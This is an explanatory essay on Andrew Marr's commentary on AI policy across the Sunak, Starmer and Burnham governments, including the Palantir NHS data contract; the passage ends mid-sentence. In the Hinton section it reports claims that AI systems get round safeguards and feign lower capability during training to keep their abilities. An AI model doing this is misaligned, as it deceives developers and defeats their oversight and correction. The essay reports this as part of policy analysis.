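# Andrew Marr on AI, democracy, jobs and British politics

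## Who Andrew Marr is and where he has spoken about AI

Andrew Marr, born in Glasgow in 1959, is a British political journalist, broadcaster and author. He covered Parliament for newspapers in the 1980s and edited the *Independent* in the late 1990s. From 2000 to 2005 he was political editor of BBC News, explaining the politics of Parliament and government to the BBC's audience. He then presented the BBC's Sunday-morning interview programme, called *The Andrew Marr Show* for most of its run, until December 2021. Since leaving the BBC he has worked mainly for LBC, a commercial talk-radio station, and the *New Statesman*, a left-leaning weekly magazine.

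Marr discusses artificial intelligence as a sideline, in a radio monologue or a few paragraphs of a diary column, often in response to a recent government action or technology company announcement. He is mostly interested in the politicians who have to deal with AI, and he does not present himself as an authority on how the systems work.

### From the BBC to LBC and the New Statesman

Leaving the BBC allowed Marr to give his opinions in public. The BBC expects its political presenters to keep their opinions to themselves, and in May 2021 he said he found this frustrating. When LBC's owner, the media company Global, signed him that November, it promised listeners an "opinion-led" programme. In Global's *New opinion-led news programme on LBC*, Marr described the work as political journalism "with no filter, in entirely my own voice". *Tonight with Andrew Marr* went on air on 7 March 2022, about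 nine months before ChatGPT launched, so giving his opinion was already part of his job when he made all his broadcasts about chatbots.

In 2022 Marr called himself "a fairly centrist social democrat", and in 2024 he gave Keir Starmer's Labour Party qualified support. By October 2025 he had changed his mind about how that government was doing. According to the notes to New Statesman's *Andrew Marr*, a podcast episode from that month, he admitted to "the journalistic sin" of optimism about Starmer. He was also stepping down as the magazine's political editor, according to the notes, and the episode was his last regular appearance on the podcast.

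He stayed on as editor at large, a senior writer who covers many subjects. He jokes about the title in *Partying with Piers and his peers* (2026), a diary column from January, where he describes himself going round the New Year parties in a stained shirt and a bulging tweed waistcoat as "an editor-at-large, large as life".

Marr still had his job at the New Statesman at the end of November 2026. Iain Dale, who was already presenting on LBC when Marr joined, wrote on 29 November in *Iain Dale's Sunday Newsletter No 380* (2026) that he loved Marr's "new 'At Large' column". The latest firm date for Marr's radio job is June 2026, when the New Statesman's contributor page, *Andrew Marr*, listed him as host of *Tonight with Andrew Marr*.

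### Three prime ministers and the arrival of chatbots

Marr's remarks on AI run across three governments, and a reader outside Britain needs the order of them.

| Prime minister | Party | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Conservative | October 2022 to July 2024 |
| Keir Starmer | Labour | July 2024 to summer 2026 |
| Andy Burnham | Labour | from summer 2026 |

The turnover was quick even by recent British standards. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, and Michigan Public's *Keir Starmer has resigned, paving way for a 7th U.K. prime minister* (2026) counted his successor as the seventh prime minister in ten years.

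AI policy changed less than the people in charge of it. In March 2023, Sunak's government set out a plan for light-touch regulation, leaving AI to existing regulators and broad principles instead of new binding law. That November, he held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. *Independent Thinking* (2023), a podcast from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, reflected the mood that week with an episode title about whether world leaders could regulate AI "before it's too late".

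Labour threw out much of what the Conservatives had done but kept the AI Security Institute, the government body that Sunak had founded to test advanced models. Starmer put substantial resources into it, according to The Spectator Australia's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), and in January 2025 he published an action plan to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy. An audit a year later found that the government had delivered 75 per cent of the plan's proposals, which the magazine called rare in Whitehall.

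On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Commons liaison committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that he warned AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had suggested that he might be "less vocal on questions of tech than his predecessor".

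A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary prose. It uses a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next words. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, told a UK Parliament committee that he was "quite uncomfortable" with the term "artificial intelligence" for such models, because it recalls an era when many people hoped to solve every problem from first principles. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots became a political subject the following year because ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to the technology and prominent technologists then began to warn publicly that its development was out of control.

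### His main statements on AI

- **29 March 2023:** an LBC monologue on the Sunak government's plan for light-touch regulation.
- **July 2023:** an interview with Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister.
- **2 November 2023:** an LBC programme on the Bletchley Park summit, with a minister and an academic as guests.
- **January 2025:** an LBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI rests.
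- **March 2025:** an article on Palantir, the American data company that supplies software to the health service in England.
- **15 April 2026:** a few lines on a new AI model in a New Statesman column about defence.
- **24 June 2026:** a New Statesman diary column on phones, jobs and a coming revolt against technology.

Seven items in a little over three years is not many for someone who writes and broadcasts as much as Marr does, and some of them are very short. In the April 2026 item, *The case for spending on defence*, only one paragraph concerns AI. In it, Marr mentions "eerie and unsettling reports" about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. He lists it third among recent technical marvels, after the return of the Artemis II spacecraft and the rescue of an airman in Iran with secret equipment that could track a heartbeat. From these he draws an epitaph for the age: "their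 machines were never so brilliant, their political leadership never so bad." He doesn't discuss Mythos in the rest of the column, where the politics is mostly about Starmer's failure to spend money on defence. But the epitaph is fairly typical of how Marr approaches AI, because it uses the technology to show up politicians' failings.

The latest dated statement in the list is Marr's June 2026 diary. He kept writing after that, as Dale's praise for the new column shows, so the diary may not be his last statement on AI.

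### How to tell Marr's views from other people's

Interviewers often say things they may not believe. They put the government's case to the opposition, the opposition's case to the government, and the public's fears to both. Whether a quotation about AI shows what Marr himself thinks therefore depends on whether he was giving his own view or putting someone else's to a guest.

Signed articles are the best evidence of Marr's views, because he chose the subject and the words. LBC's website carries both articles he wrote, such as *Britain is unprepared for war, so it's high time we get real*, and news stories by other people about what he said on air, so the byline is a better guide than the outlet. His columns are often diaries, a British form made up of short, unrelated items in a rueful, joking voice, and readers need to allow for that tone. The April column that mentions Mythos ends with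 Marr pretending to have discovered that some of the news sites on his phone are also sold on paper in shops. In January 2026 he wrote that he had carried no cash in 2025 and used his phone for nearly everything. So when he predicts in his June diary a movement of people who use coins and read maps, he is not describing how he lives.

A monologue, the scripted opinion piece that a presenter reads on air, comes close behind. It is also in his own voice, and Global promoted the programme on that basis, but later readers often get it through someone else's report. The 2023 monologue survives in print in *Andrew Marr* (Samuel, 2023), a news story on LBC's website. The headline asks whether the government had made the worst-timed announcement in British political history. Marr said that it "may go down as" one of the most unhappily timed in *modern* British political history. Because the headline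 dropped three of his qualifications, his quoted sentences are safer to rely on than the text around them.

Marr's questions to guests are only weak evidence of what he thinks, and their answers are no evidence at all. On the summit programme of November 2023, he interviewed Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, and then Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. According to the centre's own account of the evening, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Neff argued that the summit had left out the things most people care about, such as digital skills and how to work alongside powerful AI tools. Marr may have agreed with this serious criticism of Sunak's summit, but interviewing Neff does not show that he did.

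*Andrew Marr speaks with 'Godfather of AI'*, Global's promotional listing for the Hinton interview, describes Marr asking whether AI could lead to "the nightmarish scenario of machines taking over". The word "nightmarish" may be Marr's or the blurb writer's. The blurb is careless elsewhere, crediting Hinton with a Nobel Peace Prize when the prize he shared in 2024 was for physics.

Podcast remarks fall somewhere in the middle. They are his opinions, but he makes them off the cuff, with no chance to revise, and his colleagues may be steering him. They are much easier to trust when he has also put the thought in writing. His admission on the October 2025 podcast that he had been wrong about Labour is easy to trust because the magazine ran an article that month headlined "I thought Labour would fix everything. I was wrong." None of the AI statements in the list is a podcast remark of this kind.

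Towards the end of the March 2023 monologue, Marr read out a question from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology: "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked AI laboratories to pause their work for at least six months. Out of context, the question could be mistaken for an early warning of mass unemployment by Marr himself, but he said that the letter's questions came from leading people in the field and "not from me".

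Marr went on to call the letter's questions "pretty good" and used them against the government. He approved of the question about jobs, but in the passages Samuel quotes he never predicts that the jobs will go. The letter also includes a question about propaganda, but Marr had already said on his own account, earlier in the monologue, that AI could spread "completely fake news", backed up by fake voices and pictures.

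The line to quote from Marr on jobs is in his New Statesman diary of June 2026, where he wonders what middle-class life would be like "once AI has taken so many of the jobs". Unlike three years earlier, the words about lost jobs are his own. But he is speculating about Musk's forecast that the economy will be ten times bigger in ten years, and he gives no figures and names no occupations.

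## Whether ministers and Parliament understand AI

When Marr complains that British politicians are not ready for AI, he could mean any of three things. Ministers may not know what the technology does. They may know, but care more about attracting investment than about being careful. Or they may want to be careful, but lack the staff, money or legal powers to do much about it. A good briefing would solve only the first of these problems.

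Marr doesn't himself distinguish between ministers failing to understand AI, wanting the money from it, and lacking the means to deal with it. His fullest attack on AI policy, the LBC monologue of March 2023, is about ministers wanting the money. In his 2025 article on Palantir he complains about means, charging that the civil service lacks data skills. His April 2026 line calling political leadership "never so bad" is too general to count as any of the three. He has seldom accused a minister outright of not understanding AI.

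### The monologue of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 the Sunak government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a document setting out policy before any law). The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause was in the news the same day, and Marr based his monologue on the conflict between the two.

He began with the government's figure that AI had been worth £3.7 billion to the British economy the year before, and said ministers hoped to raise that by offering foreign companies less red tape. He then described chatbots as programs that "gorge information from the internet" (quoted in Samuel, 2023) and can write homework, job applications and moving poems. He called all of that "really nothing" next to what was coming. AI could drive financial markets "completely haywire", help hostile states or terrorists to develop biological weapons or crash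 power grids, and spread fake news. He added that some people believed it could one day replace humankind.

Marr read from the letter to answer anyone who took this for science fiction. It described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers cannot understand. He then returned to the white paper and suggested that this was "not necessarily the moment" for light-touch regulation "to woo overseas money".

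According to Marr's on-air summary, Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, replied that she was not denying the risks but had a framework that would allow Britain to seize the opportunities. Marr said he was "not feeling hugely reassured". Donelan accepted that the dangers existed, so Marr was accusing her of getting her priorities wrong rather than of failing to understand AI.

The white paper also made a practical case against detailed law. It argued that AI was changing so fast that such law might hold back innovation and slow the government's response to the next advance. Existing regulators also knew their own fields. A medicines regulator, for example, is better placed than a new AI office to judge a diagnostic tool. The regulators were to apply five shared principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision.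 The principles had no legal force at first, although the government expected to give regulators a duty to have regard to them later.

Marr's argument about timing does not affect any of this. The white paper would have had the same merits if the letter had made news a week later. At most, the clash suggests that ministers had missed how quickly the mood among technologists was changing.

Not all the signatories were neutral, either. Marr called them "some of the top people in artificial intelligence", which was true of some of them. But Musk had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, and that July he announced a rival company, xAI, so a halt for the leading laboratories suited him. Interested parties can still be right, and academics with no competing chatbot to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed the letter.

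Marr could have made a better argument. The letter's signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while the white paper dealt mostly with the later use of AI, by a bank or a hospital for example. A regulator of banks or medicines has little say over what a laboratory builds before anyone uses it, which is what frightened the signatories. Marr's complaint about light-touch regulation "of all of this" touches on this gap but doesn't explain it.

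Marr's accusation fits Sunak's government in March 2023 much better than it does in November 2023. In those eight months, the government partly filled the gap with the Bletchley Park summit and the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 Burnham, a Labour prime minister with no partisan reason to praise Sunak, credited him with the institute and called it "a global asset".

### The warning about infrastructure

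Of the dangers Marr listed, attacks on infrastructure are the best documented in British evidence from 2026. Most of that evidence comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency.

On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that criminals now combine cheap, capable AI models that anyone can download with tools that security professionals designed to test organisations' defences by attacking them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks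 on critical infrastructure within two years.

In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced some of its services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in the same week the Bank of England warned of risks from the most advanced models. That warning bears at least partly on Marr's fear for the markets.

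Marr identified a real danger early, but the worst of it is still a forecast, and the attacks work in more ordinary ways than his monologue suggested. The NCSC said of the autumn attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Horne blamed flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find at great scale, and the agency complained of "tech on the cheap". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing what they want. Defenders gain speed too. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

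The autumn attacks are better evidence of neglected maintenance than of ministers being too impressed by AI investment. Departments and companies had gone years without fixing their old software, and a British licence for AI laboratories wouldn't have changed that. A stricter white paper in 2023 would probably have done little to prevent the attacks.

### Blair, Neff and Hinton

Marr next discussed AI at length when he interviewed Tony Blair in July 2023. He wrote up the interview for the New Statesman, with his own opinions between the quotations.

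Blair told Marr that mastering AI was "the single biggest change" available to a government, because it could do the most to improve public services. Marr offered the mild example of digital health accounts that hold a patient's full history, as some smaller European countries have. Blair agreed, and added that schools should be able to store each pupil's tests, along with the teachers' assessments and "the interactions", and that DNA could "change the whole basis of crime-fighting". In *Tony Blair*, Marr (2023) warns readers that "many will find" these ideas disturbing.

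Marr then reminded Blair of his old enthusiasm for identity cards and asked whether a more powerful version using AI was on its way. Blair wanted the debate, and said a digital identity would help against online fraud and illegal immigration. He estimated that between half a million and a million people were in Britain without the right to be there at any one time. He accepted that the public would need protection from abuse of their data, but said that if people rejected the gains, they should at least know what they were giving up.

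Marr openly disagreed with Blair over climate change, arguing that it was a bigger issue than AI. Blair called climate change the biggest global challenge but thought that AI would be key there too, for example by shortening planning timetables. Marr's sharpest doubt is about Blair's closeness to the most important technology companies. He asks in the narration, with no answer from Blair, whether it brings "the danger of overstating the virtue of the technologies" that they sell.

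Marr (2026) returned to Blair in May with *Tony Blair’s intervention could spark a Labour civil war*, which mentions AI only in passing. He calls Blair's perspective "AI-focused, Atlanticist, big-business, monied". He also sets out an argument from Washington that Britain's net-zero policies make energy too expensive for data centres, and replies that abandoning wind farms and solar panels would not cut energy costs soon. The rest is about Labour's factions, and the article doesn't discuss whether anyone in government understands AI.

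The Bletchley summit was mainly about the extreme risks of the most advanced AI models. Gina Neff criticised this focus on Marr's programme of 2 November 2023, saying that AI was already affecting people's information, jobs and communities, and that leaving this off the table "brings its own risks". Her criticism raises the possibility that ministers could study the wrong part of the subject, which Marr had missed in his monologue. A minister could be thoroughly briefed on biological weapons, for example, but have no useful advice about AI for a school or a call centre.

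Marr said that Neff had given him a "prickle of optimism" about how regulation and development might go, and he did not treat the evening as an indictment of the government. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's account covers Neff's half of the programme but omits the answers of Paul Scully, the minister who had come on before her, so it doesn't show how well Scully knew his brief.

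Geoffrey Hinton was much gloomier when Marr asked him in January 2025 whether machines might take over. Part of his answer was to ask how many examples there are of more intelligent things being controlled by much less intelligent ones. Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* reports that Hinton compared people facing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, to three-year-olds. In his comparison, an adult who wanted power over the children could promise them free candy for a week.

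Hinton told Marr that "lots of research" showed AI systems getting round safeguards. He said some systems pretend during training to be less capable than they are, so that their makers will let them keep their abilities. "We don't know how to regulate them," he said. "Obviously, we need to." He thought the best anyone could do for now was to spend heavily on research into keeping them safe. He also said that AI had already developed consciousness, which many philosophers and AI researchers dispute.

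If Hinton was right, experts shared much of the politicians' ignorance. Donelan could have read every paper in the field in 2023 and still found no proven way to make a powerful system safe that she could write into law. That would make Marr's sarcasm only partly fair. A government can still require laboratories to run tests and report accidents promptly without knowing how to make their systems safe.

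### Burnham and the "tipping point"

By November 2026 the government's own experts were telling the prime minister something close to what Hinton had told Marr. Self reports that Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, wrote to Burnham that nobody could yet reliably show that today's safety methods would work in much more powerful systems. They added that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development and might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

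Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the exchange, which began with a question from Liam Byrne, a Labour MP. Burnham read out the institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, along with the institute's admission that it was "highly uncertain". He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI as a force for good that bad actors cannot get hold of.

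The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what the government was doing about it:

- Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while it holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
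- The Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.
- The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will make essential services such as energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours.
- A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

There are some odd gaps. The bill's new rules don't yet cover government services, even though hackers had just hit a government department. Ministers have promised only to review whether to include them. Nothing on the list compels a laboratory to hand over a model for testing. Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. More than three and a half years after Marr's monologue, the government still takes a fairly light-touch approach to the companies that build the most powerful systems.

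*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

### Does the charge still hold?

Burnham's own remarks to the committee partly supported the criticism that ministers do not understand AI. He said that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and that it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent the issue had become in his four months in office.

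In *Analogue Andy doesn’t get AI*, Tom Ough (2026) treats that as an admission of neglect. He writes that officials had briefed Burnham on AI many times and that he "simply wasn't particularly interested". He also points out that Burnham has never spoken publicly of trying a chatbot. On taking office, Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where Ough thinks Whitehall had done its best work on AI. If Ough is right, the prime minister's lack of interest damaged the state's ability to act on AI.

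Ough is a little unfair to portray Burnham as having woken up to AI only in the last week of November. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on advanced AI. Ough knows about the speech but suspects that civil servants were behind it, and says that Burnham soon went back to the cost of living.

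Andrew Orlowski makes the opposite complaint in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026). He thinks Burnham is caught up in a panic about a godlike machine that doesn't exist and may never exist. He argues that talk of a tipping point lets politicians rush through emergency measures without proper scrutiny, and that the prospect of leading the world in regulation appeals to their vanity. The point about vanity is hard to dismiss after two prime ministers in three years have turned to an international summit. But Burnham's package contains no emergency powers over AI, and the cyber bill has to go through Parliament like any other. The panic is also partly about the present, since AI companies already use AI to build their models and the NCSC is already counting attacks.

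MPs look better informed than they did in 2023. Orlowski recalls a Conservative on the science committee wondering that year how to stop an all-powerful AI that had decided to kill Britain's cows. In 2026 Byrne and his colleagues published a report on AI safety a fortnight before Burnham appeared, and by Byrne's account it contained many of the principles that the prime minister then announced. Byrne also asked him whether the laboratories would really go along with those principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories were themselves worried and thought intervention was needed, which does not commit the laboratories to anything.

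It is therefore hard to accuse Parliament of plain ignorance about AI at the end of 2026, and Burnham can mostly be criticised for coming to the subject late. The criticism that they lack the means to act is harder to answer. Chatham House said in July that the leading models and most of the computing power are in the United States. It argued that the institute gives Britain influence "that capital cannot buy", but that is influence over other people's decisions. Burnham wants his compact at a summit in November 2027, though he conceded to MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute explained the urgency in its letter, warning him that clear evidence that AI has begun to improve itself "may only become available once it is already under way".

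## The power of technology companies over the state

Britain has little say over what American AI laboratories build. It has more power over the technology companies it pays, because a customer can set terms. In *The Palantir problem*, Marr (2025) argued that the British state used this power badly when it hired Palantir, the American data company, to connect health service records in England.

Marr opens the article, which the New Statesman published on 19 March, with Keir Starmer leaving a successful meeting with Donald Trump and going straight to Palantir's Washington headquarters. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, hosted the visit, and Starmer talked warmly about how Britain would avoid over-regulating AI. Peter Mandelson, then the ambassador to Washington, accompanied Starmer. He had co-founded the advisory firm Global Counsel and had long supported Palantir in London.

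Marr puts both meetings on 28 February, which seems to be a day late but doesn't affect his argument. Starmer met Trump on 27 February, and a press photograph of the Palantir visit has the same date. *We can't trust Palantir with our NHS data* (Shaheen, 2026), a much angrier article in the same magazine, gives only the month.

### What the platform does

The Federated Data Platform (FDP) connects information that the National Health Service (NHS) keeps in many separate computer systems. Powell (2026), in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs, gives the example of a hospital scheduling an operation. Staff may have to search several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatres are free. The FDP lets them see information from those systems together, without copying everything into one central database. Each hospital trust has its own version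 and controls who can use it. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, has another version for planning, which excludes patients' names and NHS numbers.

Marr says joined-up NHS records would be very valuable because the NHS treats people of every age, class, ethnicity and condition. The records could help researchers develop medicines and help doctors target treatments at the right patients. American hospitals store their data separately and have no comparable set of records. But English hospitals use incompatible software, so the NHS struggles to find out even how long a certain procedure takes around the country, which it needs to know to plan its operating theatres properly.

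Palantir first worked for the NHS during the pandemic. In November 2023 NHS England gave a Palantir-led consortium a seven-year, £330 million contract covering up to 240 trusts and integrated care boards (the local bodies that plan and buy care). About 100 trusts had signed up when Marr wrote, and NHS England was using the consultancy KPMG to persuade the others.

The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told a Commons hearing that 170 trusts had signed up to the platform by June 2026 and 139 were live, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Those totals may overstate how widely it is used. *WIN* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, reports that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the platform had never used it.

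According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS committed itself to only three years from March 2024, with options to extend the contract by two years and then twice by one year, to a maximum of seven. Ministers could therefore leave the contract in March 2027.

### Who owns the data

Marr raises four worries about the contract: who owns the data, whether one supplier shuts out rivals, whether the state loses the skill to judge the work, and whether the supplier's politics matter.

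Critics told Marr that Palantir would anonymise the records and sell them. Louis Mosley, who runs the company in Britain, replied that this would be illegal under the contract. He said Palantir was only a data processor, meaning it handles data on another body's instructions and does not decide how the data are used. He compared the arrangement to Microsoft Word, since Microsoft does not own the articles Marr types in it.

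The terms support Mosley. NHS England says that Palantir cannot sell NHS data, even anonymised, or use them to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. The company's staff abroad cannot access personal records. Marr goes too far when he asks whether "shipping Britain's entire medical data to a US company" is shrewd, because the data stay in Britain and the platform holds only some of them.

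Access is a weaker point than ownership. At the June hearing Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that Palantir engineers and others had administrator access to an area that identifiable records passed through on their way to the national platform. He produced no evidence that Palantir had misused a record. Gill told the Health and Social Care Committee that everyone with access needed a legitimate purpose and had it for a limited time, and that auditors could check what they did. The auditors work for NHS England too, though in a separate team. Gill also apologised because NHS England's data protection assessment had misdescribed who had access, mentioning only NHS staff.

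### Whether rivals can compete

Mosley told Marr that Palantir's technology was unique and that the NHS had no more reason to build its own than to build its own MRI scanners. He expected competitors to appear eventually, as in any market. Marr wrote that this "sounds convincing", but he thought British rivals would find it increasingly hard to enter the market once the NHS had committed its IT staff and money to Palantir's system.

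Marr's example of a rival to Palantir is Infix Support, a company set up by Matt Freer, a consultant anaesthetist in Scotland. Freer used data from five years of Scottish operations to plan theatre time better. Marr reports that this raised efficiency by more than 25 per cent, which Freer reckons is equivalent to an extra 10,000 hip operations a year. Marr cites no independent check of either figure. Freer's work suggests that a small company led by a doctor can do some of this work well, but it can't show that Palantir shut him out, because the FDP covers only England.

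The June hearing produced better evidence. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the Health and Social Care Committee that his care board's own technology could match anything in Palantir's platform and also included records from family doctors and social care. He said Leeds, Dorset, Kent and London had their own systems too. Mosley was therefore wrong to call Palantir's technology unique for the boards that plan care, but he may have been closer to the truth about hospitals. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of the NHS, said that most hospitals had nothing as good, and those in Greater Manchester also use the FDP.

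Rivals do compete at a disadvantage. NHS England pays for the Palantir licences, so other companies have to charge hospitals for something the hospitals can get from Palantir without a licence fee. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* also repeats official guidance that all acute, community and mental health providers should be using the platform's core products by 2028/29. Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the FDP, told MPs that this was not an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them, but he accepted that the guidance had said "should".

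NHS England has responded to the charge of monopoly with a "Solution Exchange", through which other companies can offer applications for the platform. Nigel Shadbolt, co-founder of the Open Data Institute, told MPs that a newcomer could not yet use it to compete with an existing product. Even if that changes, the newcomer will be selling an add-on to Palantir's software.

### Why owning the data does not prevent lock-in

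Marr's worry about skills comes from an unnamed data expert, who told him that the government had outsourced all the work to one company in one go. The expert said the state would therefore learn nothing from the work, and the understanding would end up "inside Palantir". The result is vendor lock-in, where a customer depends on one supplier because leaving would cost too much or need skills the customer has lost.

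The NHS can be locked in to Palantir's software even if it owns all its records. It owns the data, the products it commissions and the "canonical data model", an agreed way of recording things so that one hospital's data match another's. Palantir keeps ownership of Foundry, the underlying commercial software. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has a safety deposit box. A trust could move its box to another vault, but it would leave behind some of the tools it had used to build the contents. For example, a hospital might keep its waiting list but have to rebuild the program that sorts it.

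Palantir also learns from the work. Wrigley told the Health and Social Care Committee that this was the first contract he had seen that mentioned "know-how", all of which belongs to the company. Shadbolt said the supplier would have gained valuable knowledge of how hospitals organise their work and what they ask of their data. Mosley's comparison with Word fails here, because Microsoft does not have to learn how a newspaper works before its journalists can use Word.

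NHS England replies that it can export its data at any time, that its own staff run many of the national products, and that the contract has terms for moving to another supplier. Gill pointed out that the government had already left other Palantir contracts, including one for the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme. But the NHS is losing people who could manage a move. Hennessy said skilled staff had taken voluntary redundancy, and Bhayat accepted that the cuts to care boards and NHS England would leave fewer digital staff. Hennessy thought the organisations with the poorest systems before Palantir arrived were now the most likely to get stuck.

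On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that he called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid over-dependence. Earlier that month, the *Financial Times* had reported that a review had concluded it was impractical to replace Palantir within four months.

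Hegarty (2026), who writes for the campaign group Foxglove, pointed out in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. Ministers therefore didn't need a replacement ready by March. This is a good objection to the four-month argument, but leaving would still have been disruptive. Thompson had told MPs that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up. The government had also made its own position worse by reaching the final autumn before the break without starting a new procurement, although its last one for the platform had taken more than 15 months.

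The state also cannot yet judge very well what it has bought. According to NHS figures reported in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to "no improvement"* (Koopman, 2026), a hospital tool cut delays by as much as 28 per cent. Hennessy warned MPs about a related measure, the length of waiting lists, because software can quickly shorten a list by removing patients who have died or already had treatment, while the people still on it may wait just as long. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said that nobody knew what would have happened without the platform.

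Imperial College London is evaluating it, with a final report due in 2029. Ministers have extended the contract without that report and will start the next tender without it too. This timetable supports Marr's complaint in 2025 that the bureaucracy lacked the data skills "to look ahead".

### Whether Palantir's politics matter

Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder, wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and said in 2023 that the NHS "makes people sick". Marr quotes both remarks and notes that Palantir is close to the American military and to Trump's circle. He is wary of technology companies that have both an anti-democratic outlook and enough money to crush British competitors. But he has little patience with people who want a supplier they agree with, and writes that Britain may be waiting a while for a "liberal, Guardian-reading" company to modernise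 the state.

Mosley denies that Palantir is political. In a BBC debate that Shaheen describes, he said that its work for the US immigration agency ICE began under Barack Obama. The magazine Prospect reports that he also ruled out bidding for Starmer's digital identity scheme, partly because it had not been in Labour's manifesto. In reply, Gill told MPs that the NHS could not choose suppliers by political preference and had to base its choice on capability, value for money and compliance with the law.

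Her rule is not enough, because some patients care who the supplier is. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 60,000 more people withdrew their records from wider NHS use in four months, and that Frith himself blamed distrust of the company. That is only about one person in a thousand in England, but the NHS still loses some of the data that the project is meant to make useful, whether or not the patients are being fair to Palantir.

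In the New Statesman's *Letter of the week* (2025), Marcia Saunders, one of Marr's readers, recalled Care.data, an NHS data scheme that failed in 2016, and warned that opt-outs would rise again if patients lost trust. The Commons health committee later used a similar argument. Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reports that the committee asked ministers to find another system by the spring "in the interest of public confidence".

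### How Marr differs from his magazine

*Britain's AI delusion*, an unsigned New Statesman editorial in the same issue as Marr's article, cites him on the value of NHS records, then describes Britain as "paying for the privilege of giving" them to Palantir. Marr's article includes Mosley's denial of this, and the contract terms support Mosley. The editorial also warns that the government risks putting a foreign power's interests before Britain's.

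Marr is milder. He writes that governments need the technology giants and that the NHS can't build its own data systems. He thinks Palantir "is only doing what it does" and blames the state bureaucracy, or what Boris Johnson's former chief adviser Dominic Cummings calls "the blob", for handing over the work in such an unbalanced way.

In *The silent coup*, Will Dunn (2026) argues that AI has captured Westminster, a much larger claim than Marr makes about technology companies and the state. Dunn reports that an act of parliament contains text from a language model, and that the Treasury used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in 2025. He fears that Britain is handing political power to whoever controls the models, most of which come from the United States and China. Like Marr, he describes a revolving door between government and the industry, and officials who don't understand what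 they are using. But Dunn is writing about software that may shape what ministers think, while Marr is writing about a badly designed contract, and nothing in Marr's article commits him to Dunn's view.

### What happened to Marr's remedies

Marr ended by asking for four "safeguards":

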